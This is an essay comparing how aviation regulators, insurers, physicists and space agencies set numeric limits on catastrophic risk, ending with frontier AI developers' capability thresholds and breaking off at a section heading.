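The mistake was in predicting how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the two accidents had to find the cause while several warnings were going off at once. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety review to Boeing employees, so outsiders had less chance to question the classification.

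After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. The estimated risk was far higher than the FAA would have accepted when certifying an aircraft, but no rule required it to ground the fleet at that point.

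Congress responded in 2020 with an aircraft certification law that, among other things, called for clearer documentation of how quickly pilots are assumed to respond to failures. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time, and to consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing. Once the response passes these checks, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew succeeds. The FAA says calculating the probability of a crew error is not currently feasible, so the classification still relies on the judgement of engineers and pilots.

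### Many generators, many flights

No one has directly measured a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years without an accident to support that figure with 95% confidence. But a part that fails once in 100,000 hours will fail about 30 times a year in the same fleet. The manufacturer can estimate that rate quite well and then combine it with the rate for an independent backup.

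There are fewer reactors than airliners, but reactors contain many similar pumps, valves and generators. If American plants test 200 emergency generators once a month, and one start in 50 fails, engineers will see about 48 failures a year. They can learn how reliable the generators are without waiting for a meltdown. This works only if the generators are similar enough that engineers can learn about one plant's from a failure at another, and if the parts fail independently or the engineers have found the shared causes.

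The nuclear industry lacked such methods when it began to discuss numerical limits. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a limit in 1967, eight years before the Reactor Safety Study showed how to estimate the risk of a whole plant. Some experts made this point at the AI Action Summit when others doubted that frontier AI could follow the nuclear and aviation example, according to an OECD article also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

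Even in aviation, the FAA uses probabilities only where it thinks engineers can estimate them. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the limits because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Complex software can have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers follow a development process that is more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe. The FAA's list of outside events that engineers must consider includes lightning, ice and birds, but leaves out sabotage and other deliberate acts.

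## Insurers: limits set by return period

An insurer can't make hurricanes rarer, so it limits how much it might have to pay when one hits. It usually states the limit as the loss at a given return period, which is the inverse of a yearly probability. For example, there is a 0.5% chance in any year that losses will reach or exceed the 1-in-200-year loss.

### Ten thousand simulated years

An insurer can't work out its 1-in-200-year hurricane loss from past claims, because most of the buildings it covers are much less than 200 years old. Instead, it uses a catastrophe model, a program that simulates thousands of possible years of storms or earthquakes. For each event, the model estimates the wind or shaking at every insured building and the resulting damage. It then applies the policy terms to calculate what the insurer would pay.

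Suppose the model simulates 10,000 years and the insurer ranks them by total loss, largest first. The 100th largest is the 1-in-100-year loss, because 100 of the 10,000 years were at least that bad. The 50th largest is the 1-in-200-year loss, and the 40th is the 1-in-250-year loss. An exceedance curve plots these losses against their probabilities, as the Dutch frequency-fatality curve does for deaths. Insurers also draw a version for the largest single event of each year.

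A loss at a return period shows where the worst years begin, but not how bad they get. Two insurers could each have a 1-in-200-year loss of $400 million. At the first, the 50 worst years might all cost between $400 million and $500 million, averaging $450 million. At the second, 40 of the 50 worst years might cost about the same as the first insurer's, while the other ten cost $4 billion each. The second insurer's average loss over the 50 years would be $1.16 billion, more than two and a half times the first's.

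European law uses the point on the curve rather than the average beyond it. Under Solvency II, which took full effect in January 2016 according to Arch Capital's *2025 Form 10-K* (2026), an insurer must have enough capital to absorb a loss it has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the next year. The requirement covers losses from falling investments and failed systems as well as catastrophes. Britain kept a version of the rule after leaving the EU. Swiss regulators instead use the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which would distinguish between the two insurers.

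An insurer that falls below the European requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital. If it falls below a second, lower requirement and can't recover quickly, it loses its licence. A supervisor can therefore act while the insurer can still pay its claims.

Lloyd's of London, a market in which separately funded groups called syndicates sell insurance, also restricts losses beyond the 1-in-200 point. Its rules for 2027, in *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), apply to syndicates that have their own models of insurance claims. A syndicate's 1-in-500-year claims must not exceed 135% of its 1-in-200-year claims. The second insurer would still pass, because the ten years that cost $4 billion are beyond the 1-in-500 point. Its 1-in-500-year loss is the 20th largest, which is at most $500 million, or 125% of its 1-in-200-year loss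 of $400 million.

### What Arch and Lancashire publish

Arch Capital is a Bermuda-based insurer and reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). It limits its 1-in-250-year loss from one severe catastrophe in any zone to about 25% of its tangible shareholders' equity, according to *Arch SASB 2025*. The loss is counted after payouts from Arch's own reinsurance, and tangible equity is the shareholders' stake in the company without goodwill and other intangible assets.

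At the end of 2025 that equity was $23 billion, so the limit was about $5.7 billion. Arch's largest modelled loss, from a windstorm in south-east Florida, was $1.9 billion, or 8.2% of equity. Arch could have tripled that exposure without reaching its limit. It reserves the right to change the limit at any time.

The dollar limit rises as the company grows. Arch's largest modelled loss was 8.1% of tangible equity in January 2016 and 8.2% in January 2026, but in dollars it rose from $489 million to $1.9 billion. This makes sense for shareholders, because a larger company can absorb a larger loss, but it would make much less sense as a limit on harm to other people, because a company could endanger more of them after a profitable year.

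Lancashire, a smaller insurer and reinsurer, defines its risk tolerance as the most capital it is prepared to expose to a given risk, generally as estimated by a model. Lancashire Holdings' *Consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* shows how much of the company's tangible capital a single catastrophe could cost, but these figures are modelled losses, not limits.

| Catastrophe | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-250-year loss |
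| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane, Gulf of Mexico (Florida to Texas) | 19.8% | 27.3% |
| Hurricane, rest of the US | 14.1% | 24.7% |
| Earthquake, California | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Windstorm, Europe | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Earthquake, Pacific Northwest | 2.4% | 10.4% |

The choice of return period can change which danger looks worse. At 1 in 100 years, a Pacific Northwest earthquake would cost the insurer Lancashire less than half as much as a European windstorm, but at 1 in 250 years it would cost slightly more. The fault off that coast last produced a giant earthquake in 1700, so a board that considered only 1-in-100-year losses would pay little attention to the earthquake risk.

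Lancashire's Gulf hurricane figure of 27.3% would be further above Arch's limit if it were measured against equity alone, because Lancashire includes long-term debt in its capital. Each company chooses its own denominator as well as its own limit, which makes such limits hard for an outsider to compare.

According to its *Strategic report*, Lancashire Holdings monitors its tolerances by modelling losses from natural catastrophes at least twice a quarter, and all these losses stayed within tolerance in 2025. The chief risk officer may go directly to regulators if management does not deal properly with a concern.

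### From the board's sentence to one hotel

An underwriter, who decides which policies to sell, can't apply a percentage of capital to a single building. The following example, with invented figures, shows how an insurer could turn that percentage into a limit she can use.

The board writes, "No 1-in-250-year catastrophe in any region will cost us more than 20% of our capital."

1. The insurer has $2 billion of capital, so the most it may lose is $400 million after reinsurance.
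2. The board divides this by region and peril. It allows the full $400 million for Florida hurricanes, $300 million for California earthquakes and $200 million for European windstorms. These add up to more than $400 million because no single event could cause all three losses.
3. Reinsurers would pay $200 million of the Florida loss, so the policies there may lose $600 million. Managers allot $360 million to the coast around Miami and $240 million to the rest of the state.
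4. According to the model, the 1-in-250-year loss around Miami is 12% of the total sums insured there. Dividing $360 million by 12% gives $3 billion, which is the most that the underwriters may insure in the zone.

Suppose the zone's policies already total $2.97 billion when a broker asks the insurer to cover a $40 million hotel. Accepting would take the total to $3.01 billion, which is over the limit, so the underwriter has to refuse, however good the premium. She could instead cover a $30 million share or wait for another policy to expire. The insurer could also buy more reinsurance, which would raise the limit.

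This works well as an operating limit. The underwriter can apply it without knowing anything about hurricanes or probability. She can see whether a policy would break the limit before she signs it, and an auditor can check the total later. A bank employee who has promised to obey every law has nothing as easy to check.

But if underwriters gradually replaced concrete hotels with wooden beach houses of the same insured value, the total sum insured would stay at $3 billion while the likely damage rose. The insurer has to rerun the model regularly to catch this. Insurers also set other limits. Lancashire, for example, has a normal maximum for a single risk in each class of business and gives each underwriter a defined limit of authority.

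The board's sentence also has a gap, because it limits the loss from one event but not the combined losses over a year. If all three regions had losses at their limits in the same year, the insurer would lose $900 million, or 45% of its capital, without breaking the rule.

### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Modellers have long records of hurricanes but much less data on large cyberattacks. Lloyd's deals with such events by telling syndicates to assume they happen. According to its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, Lloyd's uses mandatory scenarios to test both individual syndicates and the whole market.

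For 2027, each syndicate's business forecast must include its losses in two marine disasters, the loss of a major industrial complex, two terrorist attacks, an aviation collision, two liability scenarios and four cyber scenarios. The syndicate must also choose two more realistic events that would expose it to large losses the other scenarios don't cover.

Lloyd's caps a syndicate's loss in each prescribed scenario at 80% of the syndicate's "ECA-plus-Profit" before reinsurance and 30% after. ECA-plus-Profit is the capital Lloyd's requires for the syndicate (the economic capital assessment, or ECA) plus the syndicate's forecast profit.

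If the two come to $500 million, the syndicate may lose at most $150 million after reinsurance. A syndicate that would lose $170 million in one of the cyber scenarios has to sell less cyber insurance or buy more reinsurance. The cap doesn't depend on the event's probability, so it applies even to an attack expected only once in 10,000 years. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures also applies regardless of their probability.

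Probability still influences which scenarios Lloyd's includes, because someone has to decide that an aviation collision is realistic and that some worse event is not. A syndicate can therefore comply with every cap and still be exposed to a disaster that isn't on the list. The two scenarios each syndicate chooses itself should help, but the caps apply to them only if the syndicate uses Lloyd's standard model. A syndicate with its own model has to report its losses in these two scenarios but doesn't have to keep them below 30%.

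Lloyd's also wants a realistic forecast of the largest loss a syndicate anticipates, not an absolute maximum. Some syndicates had previously reported the upper limit of their risk appetite, which was well above anything they expected to insure.

Lloyd's prohibits syndicates from insuring against war or nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological events unless it gives express permission in advance, though some classes of insurance are exempt. Syndicates that get permission must then report how much they expect to cover in defined countries and regions.

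### Andrew, Katrina and a software update

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion. Around ten of them failed. Many insurers had estimated their risk from the claims of recent decades, when few strong hurricanes had struck Florida, even though developers had been filling the coast with houses. A 1986 industry study of whether insurers could survive an extreme year had used a scenario of two hurricanes costing $7 billion each. Catastrophe models already existed in 1992, but most insurers adopted them only after Andrew.

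Insurers who used models still faced another large surprise when Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005. The modelling firms' first estimates of insured losses mostly went no higher than about $25 billion, but the eventual figure was around $40 billion. The models had not properly allowed for the failure of the levees in New Orleans, which left most of the city under water for weeks. Some insurers had also entered poor data. For example, they had recorded floating casinos on the Mississippi coast as ordinary buildings, so the model treated them as much sturdier than they were.

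In 2011, insurers' figures changed without any hurricane, because Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the main modelling firms, released version 11 of its American hurricane model. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, in its briefing *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), called it the largest version change in RMS's history. RMS had studied billions of dollars of claims and concluded, among other things, that hurricanes stay destructive farther inland than it had thought.

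Estimated losses for the portfolios RMS analysed rose by 20% to 100%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). For some properties, the broker Marsh estimated that the change in losses could range from a 50% fall to a 300% rise (Leader's Edge, 2011).

The change had uneven effects in Florida. According to Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves Use of Revised RMS Hurricane Model* (2011), RMS said that expected losses across the state had risen by only 6.5%, and the estimated wind risk in Miami-Dade and some other coastal areas went down. But many companies that specialized in insuring inland homes saw their figures rise by 50% to 70%, according to the same article, even though they held the same policies on the same houses as before.

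*The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reported that the 1-in-100-year loss for the industry as a whole rose by about 50%. A presentation by Liberty Mutual Reinsurance (2012) described the same change in terms of probability. The old model's 1-in-100-year loss had become 150% more likely, which makes it a 1-in-40-year loss. A board that had kept within a 1-in-100-year limit would have learned that, on the new estimate, it had been accepting two and a half times the probability it intended.

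In the Miami example, a similar revision might raise the 1-in-250-year loss from 12% of sums insured to 18%. (The actual revision lowered the estimated risk there, but the arithmetic is the same for any zone.) The loss on $3 billion of policies could then reach $540 million, and the insurer's Florida loss after reinsurance would rise from $400 million to $580 million, or 29% of its capital. To get back to 20%, the insurer would have to buy another $180 million of reinsurance or cut its sums insured in the zone to $2 billion, which would put an underwriter who had obeyed every rule $1 billion over her limit.

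An insurer in this position can raise prices, but IA Magazine's *Model Mayhem* points out that regulators may forbid this. It can also put more capital behind the policies, but it has to take that capital from business that may be more profitable. A company that set the original limit might be tempted to raise it, or to prefer another firm's model. But policies usually last only a year, so the insurer can correct its exposure much faster than a Dutch town can move houses that a new calculation has put inside the risk contour.

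The revision was also an improvement, if the new science was better. An analyst told the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission (2011) that RMS had not made a major change to the model for eight years. If RMS had refused to change it, insurers' limits would have been stable, but their exposure would have been no safer.

Lloyd's now requires syndicates to test their capital in case their models are wrong. They must report what would happen to it if losses from their most important region and peril were 25% higher than modelled. US windstorms have a separate test. The 25% test is useful, though many of the changes in 2011 were larger than that.

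S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* found that losses from natural catastrophes in 2025 stayed within modelled expectations. But the industry had no major hurricane or earthquake that year, so this is weak evidence that the estimates behind the 1-in-250-year limits are right.

### Where the insurer's loss ends

An insurer's policies and its capital both cap its loss. If it covers $3 billion of property around Miami, its claims for that property cannot exceed $3 billion, even if a storm flattens every building. The shareholders of an insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose no more than that $2 billion, however large the claims are.

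Someone else then has to bear the losses the insurer can't cover. In Britain, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays eligible customers of failed insurers and raises the money through levies on other insurers. Lloyd's has a Central Fund for members that can't meet their claims. Since June 2026, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has also been able to ask most insurers how they would close down in an orderly way while still solvent. These arrangements make a 1-in-200 standard tolerable. The rule allows a solvent insurer a small chance of failure each year because its customers and competitors will survive the failure.

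The standard also takes almost no account of events much rarer than 1 in 200 years. Suppose an event that would kill everyone had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. It would occur in about ten of the 10,000 simulated years. If the insurer counted those ten as its worst losses, the loss that used to rank 40th would rank 50th. Its 1-in-200-year loss would then equal its old 1-in-250-year loss, and a modest amount of extra capital would satisfy the regulator, even though the chance of human extinction over 50 years would be nearly 5%.

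Even this overstates the effect, because a real insurer would leave the event out altogether. Nobody would survive to make a claim.

A much longer return period would not solve the problem. An insurer could calculate its one-in-a-million-year loss, but the figure would be measured in money and could not exceed the total of its policy limits. It would also depend on a model that had never been tested against a comparable event. Arch warns that even its 1-in-250-year figure is not its total potential loss, and Lancashire warns that a loss outside its models could exceed its estimates.

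### "Absolute" exclusions for AI

Insurers refuse to cover some dangers instead of putting a number on them. They have long excluded war and nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, and some have begun to do the same with AI.

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability insurance, including directors' liability and professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' approval for AI exclusions that year, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026.

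An insurer might prefer a ban partly because the method in the Miami example is hard to apply to AI losses. The board could set separate limits for Florida, California and Europe because one storm or earthquake would not hit all three. But a faulty update to a widely used AI model could affect customers in every region on the same day. Insurers also have no long record of such losses from which to draw an exceedance curve.

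An insurer can keep an absolute limit of this kind because it controls whether it offers the cover. A court can enforce the exclusion by reading the contract, without estimating any probability. People may still argue about how the exclusion defines AI. Excluding claims that involve any use of AI could leave an ordinary business uninsured because its accounting software contains a small AI feature, while excluding only generative AI leaves other systems covered.

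Other insurers have decided that they can limit AI losses without excluding them. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began to offer insurance, backed by Lloyd's insurers, against AI errors. Both can cap what they pay on each policy to keep their total exposure within an amount they can afford.

An exclusion protects the insurer's capital but doesn't make an AI system less dangerous. If an accident happens, the company responsible may be unable to pay the people harmed. The exclusion may also remove a check on that company, because an insurer that covers AI losses has a reason to inspect the system and demand safeguards before selling the policy.

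## Earlier limits on extinction-level risk: Trinity, colliders and Mars samples

Insurers can leave human extinction out of their models, but some physicists and space agencies have had to consider it because their own projects might conceivably have caused it. Before the first atomic bomb test, a senior physicist reportedly chose a probability of catastrophe he would accept. Physicists who reviewed a particle collider published upper bounds on the danger but didn't say how much danger would be acceptable. For a mission to bring rocks back from Mars, experts set a limit on the probability that a single Martian particle would escape, which would have to happen before any harm could occur.

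### Three in a million

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse atomic nuclei in it. The fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took this concern to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

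Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, later described his decision to the novelist Pearl Buck, whose article appeared in *American Weekly* on 8 March 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued. Some later accounts give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The "Compton constant", a probability that some researchers want AI firms to calculate, is named after this story.

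Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes Compton's remark that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that is zero tolerance, but he was apparently willing to accept a risk of almost three in a million.

Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the figure. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away, and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains at every temperature, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest.

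To turn the safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely they were to have the ratio wrong by that much, and they didn't. They did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work.

Kent finds the analysis convincing but thinks Compton probably did name the figure, because he never corrected Buck's article. When Kent asked for Bethe's opinion in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In a 1991 interview published by Scientific American, Bethe had said that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

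Accounts also differ on what the physicists knew before the Trinity test in July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that they did the calculations only after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10%. But Bethe remembered Konopinski working on the problem at Los Alamos, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. The 1946 report may be a later version of work they had done before the test.

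Bethe was right that the air could not ignite, so no number of tests would have ignited it. But Compton had to decide beforehand, so his limit on acceptable risk also had to cover the chance that the physicists might be wrong. Nobody outside the project could hold him to that limit, because the public first read about it 14 years later.

### The Moon as a safety record

In 1999, newspapers reported fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that would smash gold nuclei together. Most of the concern was about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

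Brookhaven asked four physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yale to review the danger, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory alone ruled out a catastrophe. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable enough, small enough for a collision to produce, and negatively charged, and each of these seemed unlikely.

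They also looked for evidence that didn't depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, some of the damage should be visible.

This argument works best for another feared disaster, in which a collision turns empty space into a different, lethal state that spreads at the speed of light. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 over ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by 10^47 gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the probability of disaster.

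The panel estimated the risk from strangelets using the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei there about 10^28 times. The panel assumed that only one strangelet in a million would survive slowing down in lunar soil, which leaves the equivalent of 10^22 tests. Because the Moon still exists, the panel took the chance of disaster per collision to be at most one in 10^22. For RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions, the total chance is then at most 2 × 10^-11, or one in 50 billion.

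The result depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's.

| Collisions counted as similar | Bound on disaster over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Iron with iron, at an older collider's energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold with iron, at the older collider's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1, which is no bound at all |

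Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because they expected lower energies to produce strangelets more easily. A reader who wanted the closest match to RHIC would choose the last row, for which the Moon provides no evidence.

Another gap was the speed of the strangelets. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet it made might be moving fast enough to break apart in the soil. RHIC's beams would meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, and from this they calculated that the risk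 was at most one in 50 million over RHIC's ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a loophole even in that bound. A strangelet that lasted for a tiny fraction of a second could start to grow at RHIC, but one in space would decay long before it reached a star.

### 120 expected deaths

Kent multiplied a one in 50 million chance of extinction by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The panel's bound of one in 100,000 gave 60,000. He argued that the government would never have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

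These figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent thought current theory implied that it was. He objected that physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient on their own. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent criticized it, and the revised paper expressly declines to say what probability would be acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

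Dar and colleagues made a different mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound on the risk was one in 500 million per year, which would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

Kent proposed a stricter standard based on British rules for radioactive waste, which required the yearly risk from certain natural events at a disposal site to be below one in a million. Such an event might kill about five people. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger, so he divided the limit by a billion and got 10^-15 a year. He argued that the limit should be about 10^-22 if future generations count equally. That calculation assumes ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, for the next billion years, so it is at best a rough illustration.

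Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others objected that Kent had counted the experiment's risks but not its benefits, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. Kent partly accepted this but replied that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, which is how the experiment's risk had been described to the public.

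Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent put that natural risk at about one in a billion a year. The test is easy to state, but it would let a collider's operators impose a new danger on everyone because another danger already exists. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

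Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds for risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to be included. Brookhaven had chosen its own reviewers. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that the CERN group worked for a rival laboratory that might have gained from a delay at RHIC. But CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion experiments.

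Any argument from survival also faces the problem that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to allow for this by using the Earth's relatively late formation to derive a new bound, which implied a risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that their method works only if a catastrophe would also stop planets from forming, which most of the feared ones would not. Even if the bound is sound, it is 1,000 times weaker than Kent's proposed limit.

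### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a very low probability in a safety report. The report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

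The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

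The result depends on how dangerous the world would be if the argument failed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

The flaw accounts for most of the risk in the first two rows but only doubles it in the third. A defender of RHIC would choose the third row or something lower. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray evidence, even if real, would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet.

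Retraction rates and the length of a paper's argument both help in judging whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that top journals do. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The argument in the paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

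Physicists have made large mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

Stating an even smaller probability doesn't help much if the reasoning behind it could be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up in 2008. A reader who thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance of a relevant mistake should care very little whether the stated probability is 10^-40 or 10^-30.

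Ord and colleagues preferred a series of separate arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. In a 2008 study, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

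But physicists use many of the same theories in each argument, so a single mistake could undermine all three. Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety were not independent.

One objection is that uncertainty might lower a risk as easily as raise it. But a stated risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it has much more room to rise. A second objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. That reply works for pencils but helps less when someone has suggested a far-fetched mechanism for only one of the two choices.

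They also accept that their paper may be wrong. If a reader gives it only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in 10 million.

None of this shows that the LHC was dangerous. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but CERN ran the machine anyway.

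A numeric limit on extinction risk therefore has to apply to the total probability, including the chance that the risk calculation is wrong. Otherwise an organization could meet any limit by submitting a calculation with a low enough result, however unreliable.

### One particle from Mars

Rocks from Mars could conceivably contain living organisms, and scientists can't say how likely those organisms would be to harm life on Earth. The planners of a sample-return mission avoided the question by limiting the chance that anything escapes.

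In 2012 a group of experts convened by the European Science Foundation, at the request of the European Space Agency, recommended a limit of one in a million on the probability that a mission would release a single unsterilized Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across. Earlier plans had used the same probability for particles larger than 0.2 micrometres. The group chose the smaller size because biologists had since learned more about very small microbes and about even smaller particles that carry genes between them. Meeting the old limit would not have ensured that these were contained.

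Engineers can divide this limit among the ways a particle might escape. They could allow a quarter of a millionth each for a container breaking at landing, Martian dust on the outside, micrometeoroid damage and a leak during recovery. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to seal the sample container inside further vessels in space and sterilize any dust that remained exposed. Engineers would design the capsule to land without a parachute and survive the hard impact, because a parachute might fail to open.

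Engineers can test seals and drop-test capsules, but they have to estimate the overall probability from the failure rates of the parts, as they would for a nuclear reactor. The limit is cautious in one way, because a particle could escape without doing harm.

The number was advisory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but it sets no probability. Nobody has yet had to decide whether a finished mission meets the limit. In January 2026 the US Congress withdrew support for NASA's existing return programme, so the samples that the Perseverance rover collected remain on Mars.

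## AI developers: capability thresholds in place of a ban or a number

A Mars mission can limit the chance that a particle escapes even though nobody knows what the particle would do afterwards. Frontier AI developers also set their limits at a point before the harm, using capability thresholds such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They mostly describe how much risk may remain with words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently".

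At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised something close to a tolerance. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures, and they mostly chose capabilities.

### The number inside a capability threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organization SaferAI, describes how such a threshold should work. The company picks a level on a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and pairs it with a required level of protection, such as the share of dangerous requests its filters must block. If a model reaches the risk level, the company must meet the required level of protection or pause. The company should also be able to explain why this protection keeps the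 remaining risk below the company's tolerance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year would ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and one in 1,000 of them would carry out a mass-casualty attack if the model helped fully. Without safeguards, the model would lead to an attack about once in five years. The company requires filters that stop 99% of these people, which reduces the frequency to about once in 500 years. The company is therefore accepting a risk of about one in 500 a year, even though nobody there has written that number down. If its board wanted a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the filters could let through only one in 2,000 of these people.

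Real companies can't easily do this calculation because they don't know how many people would try or how many would succeed, but someone still has to decide whether 99% is good enough.

### What five developers have written

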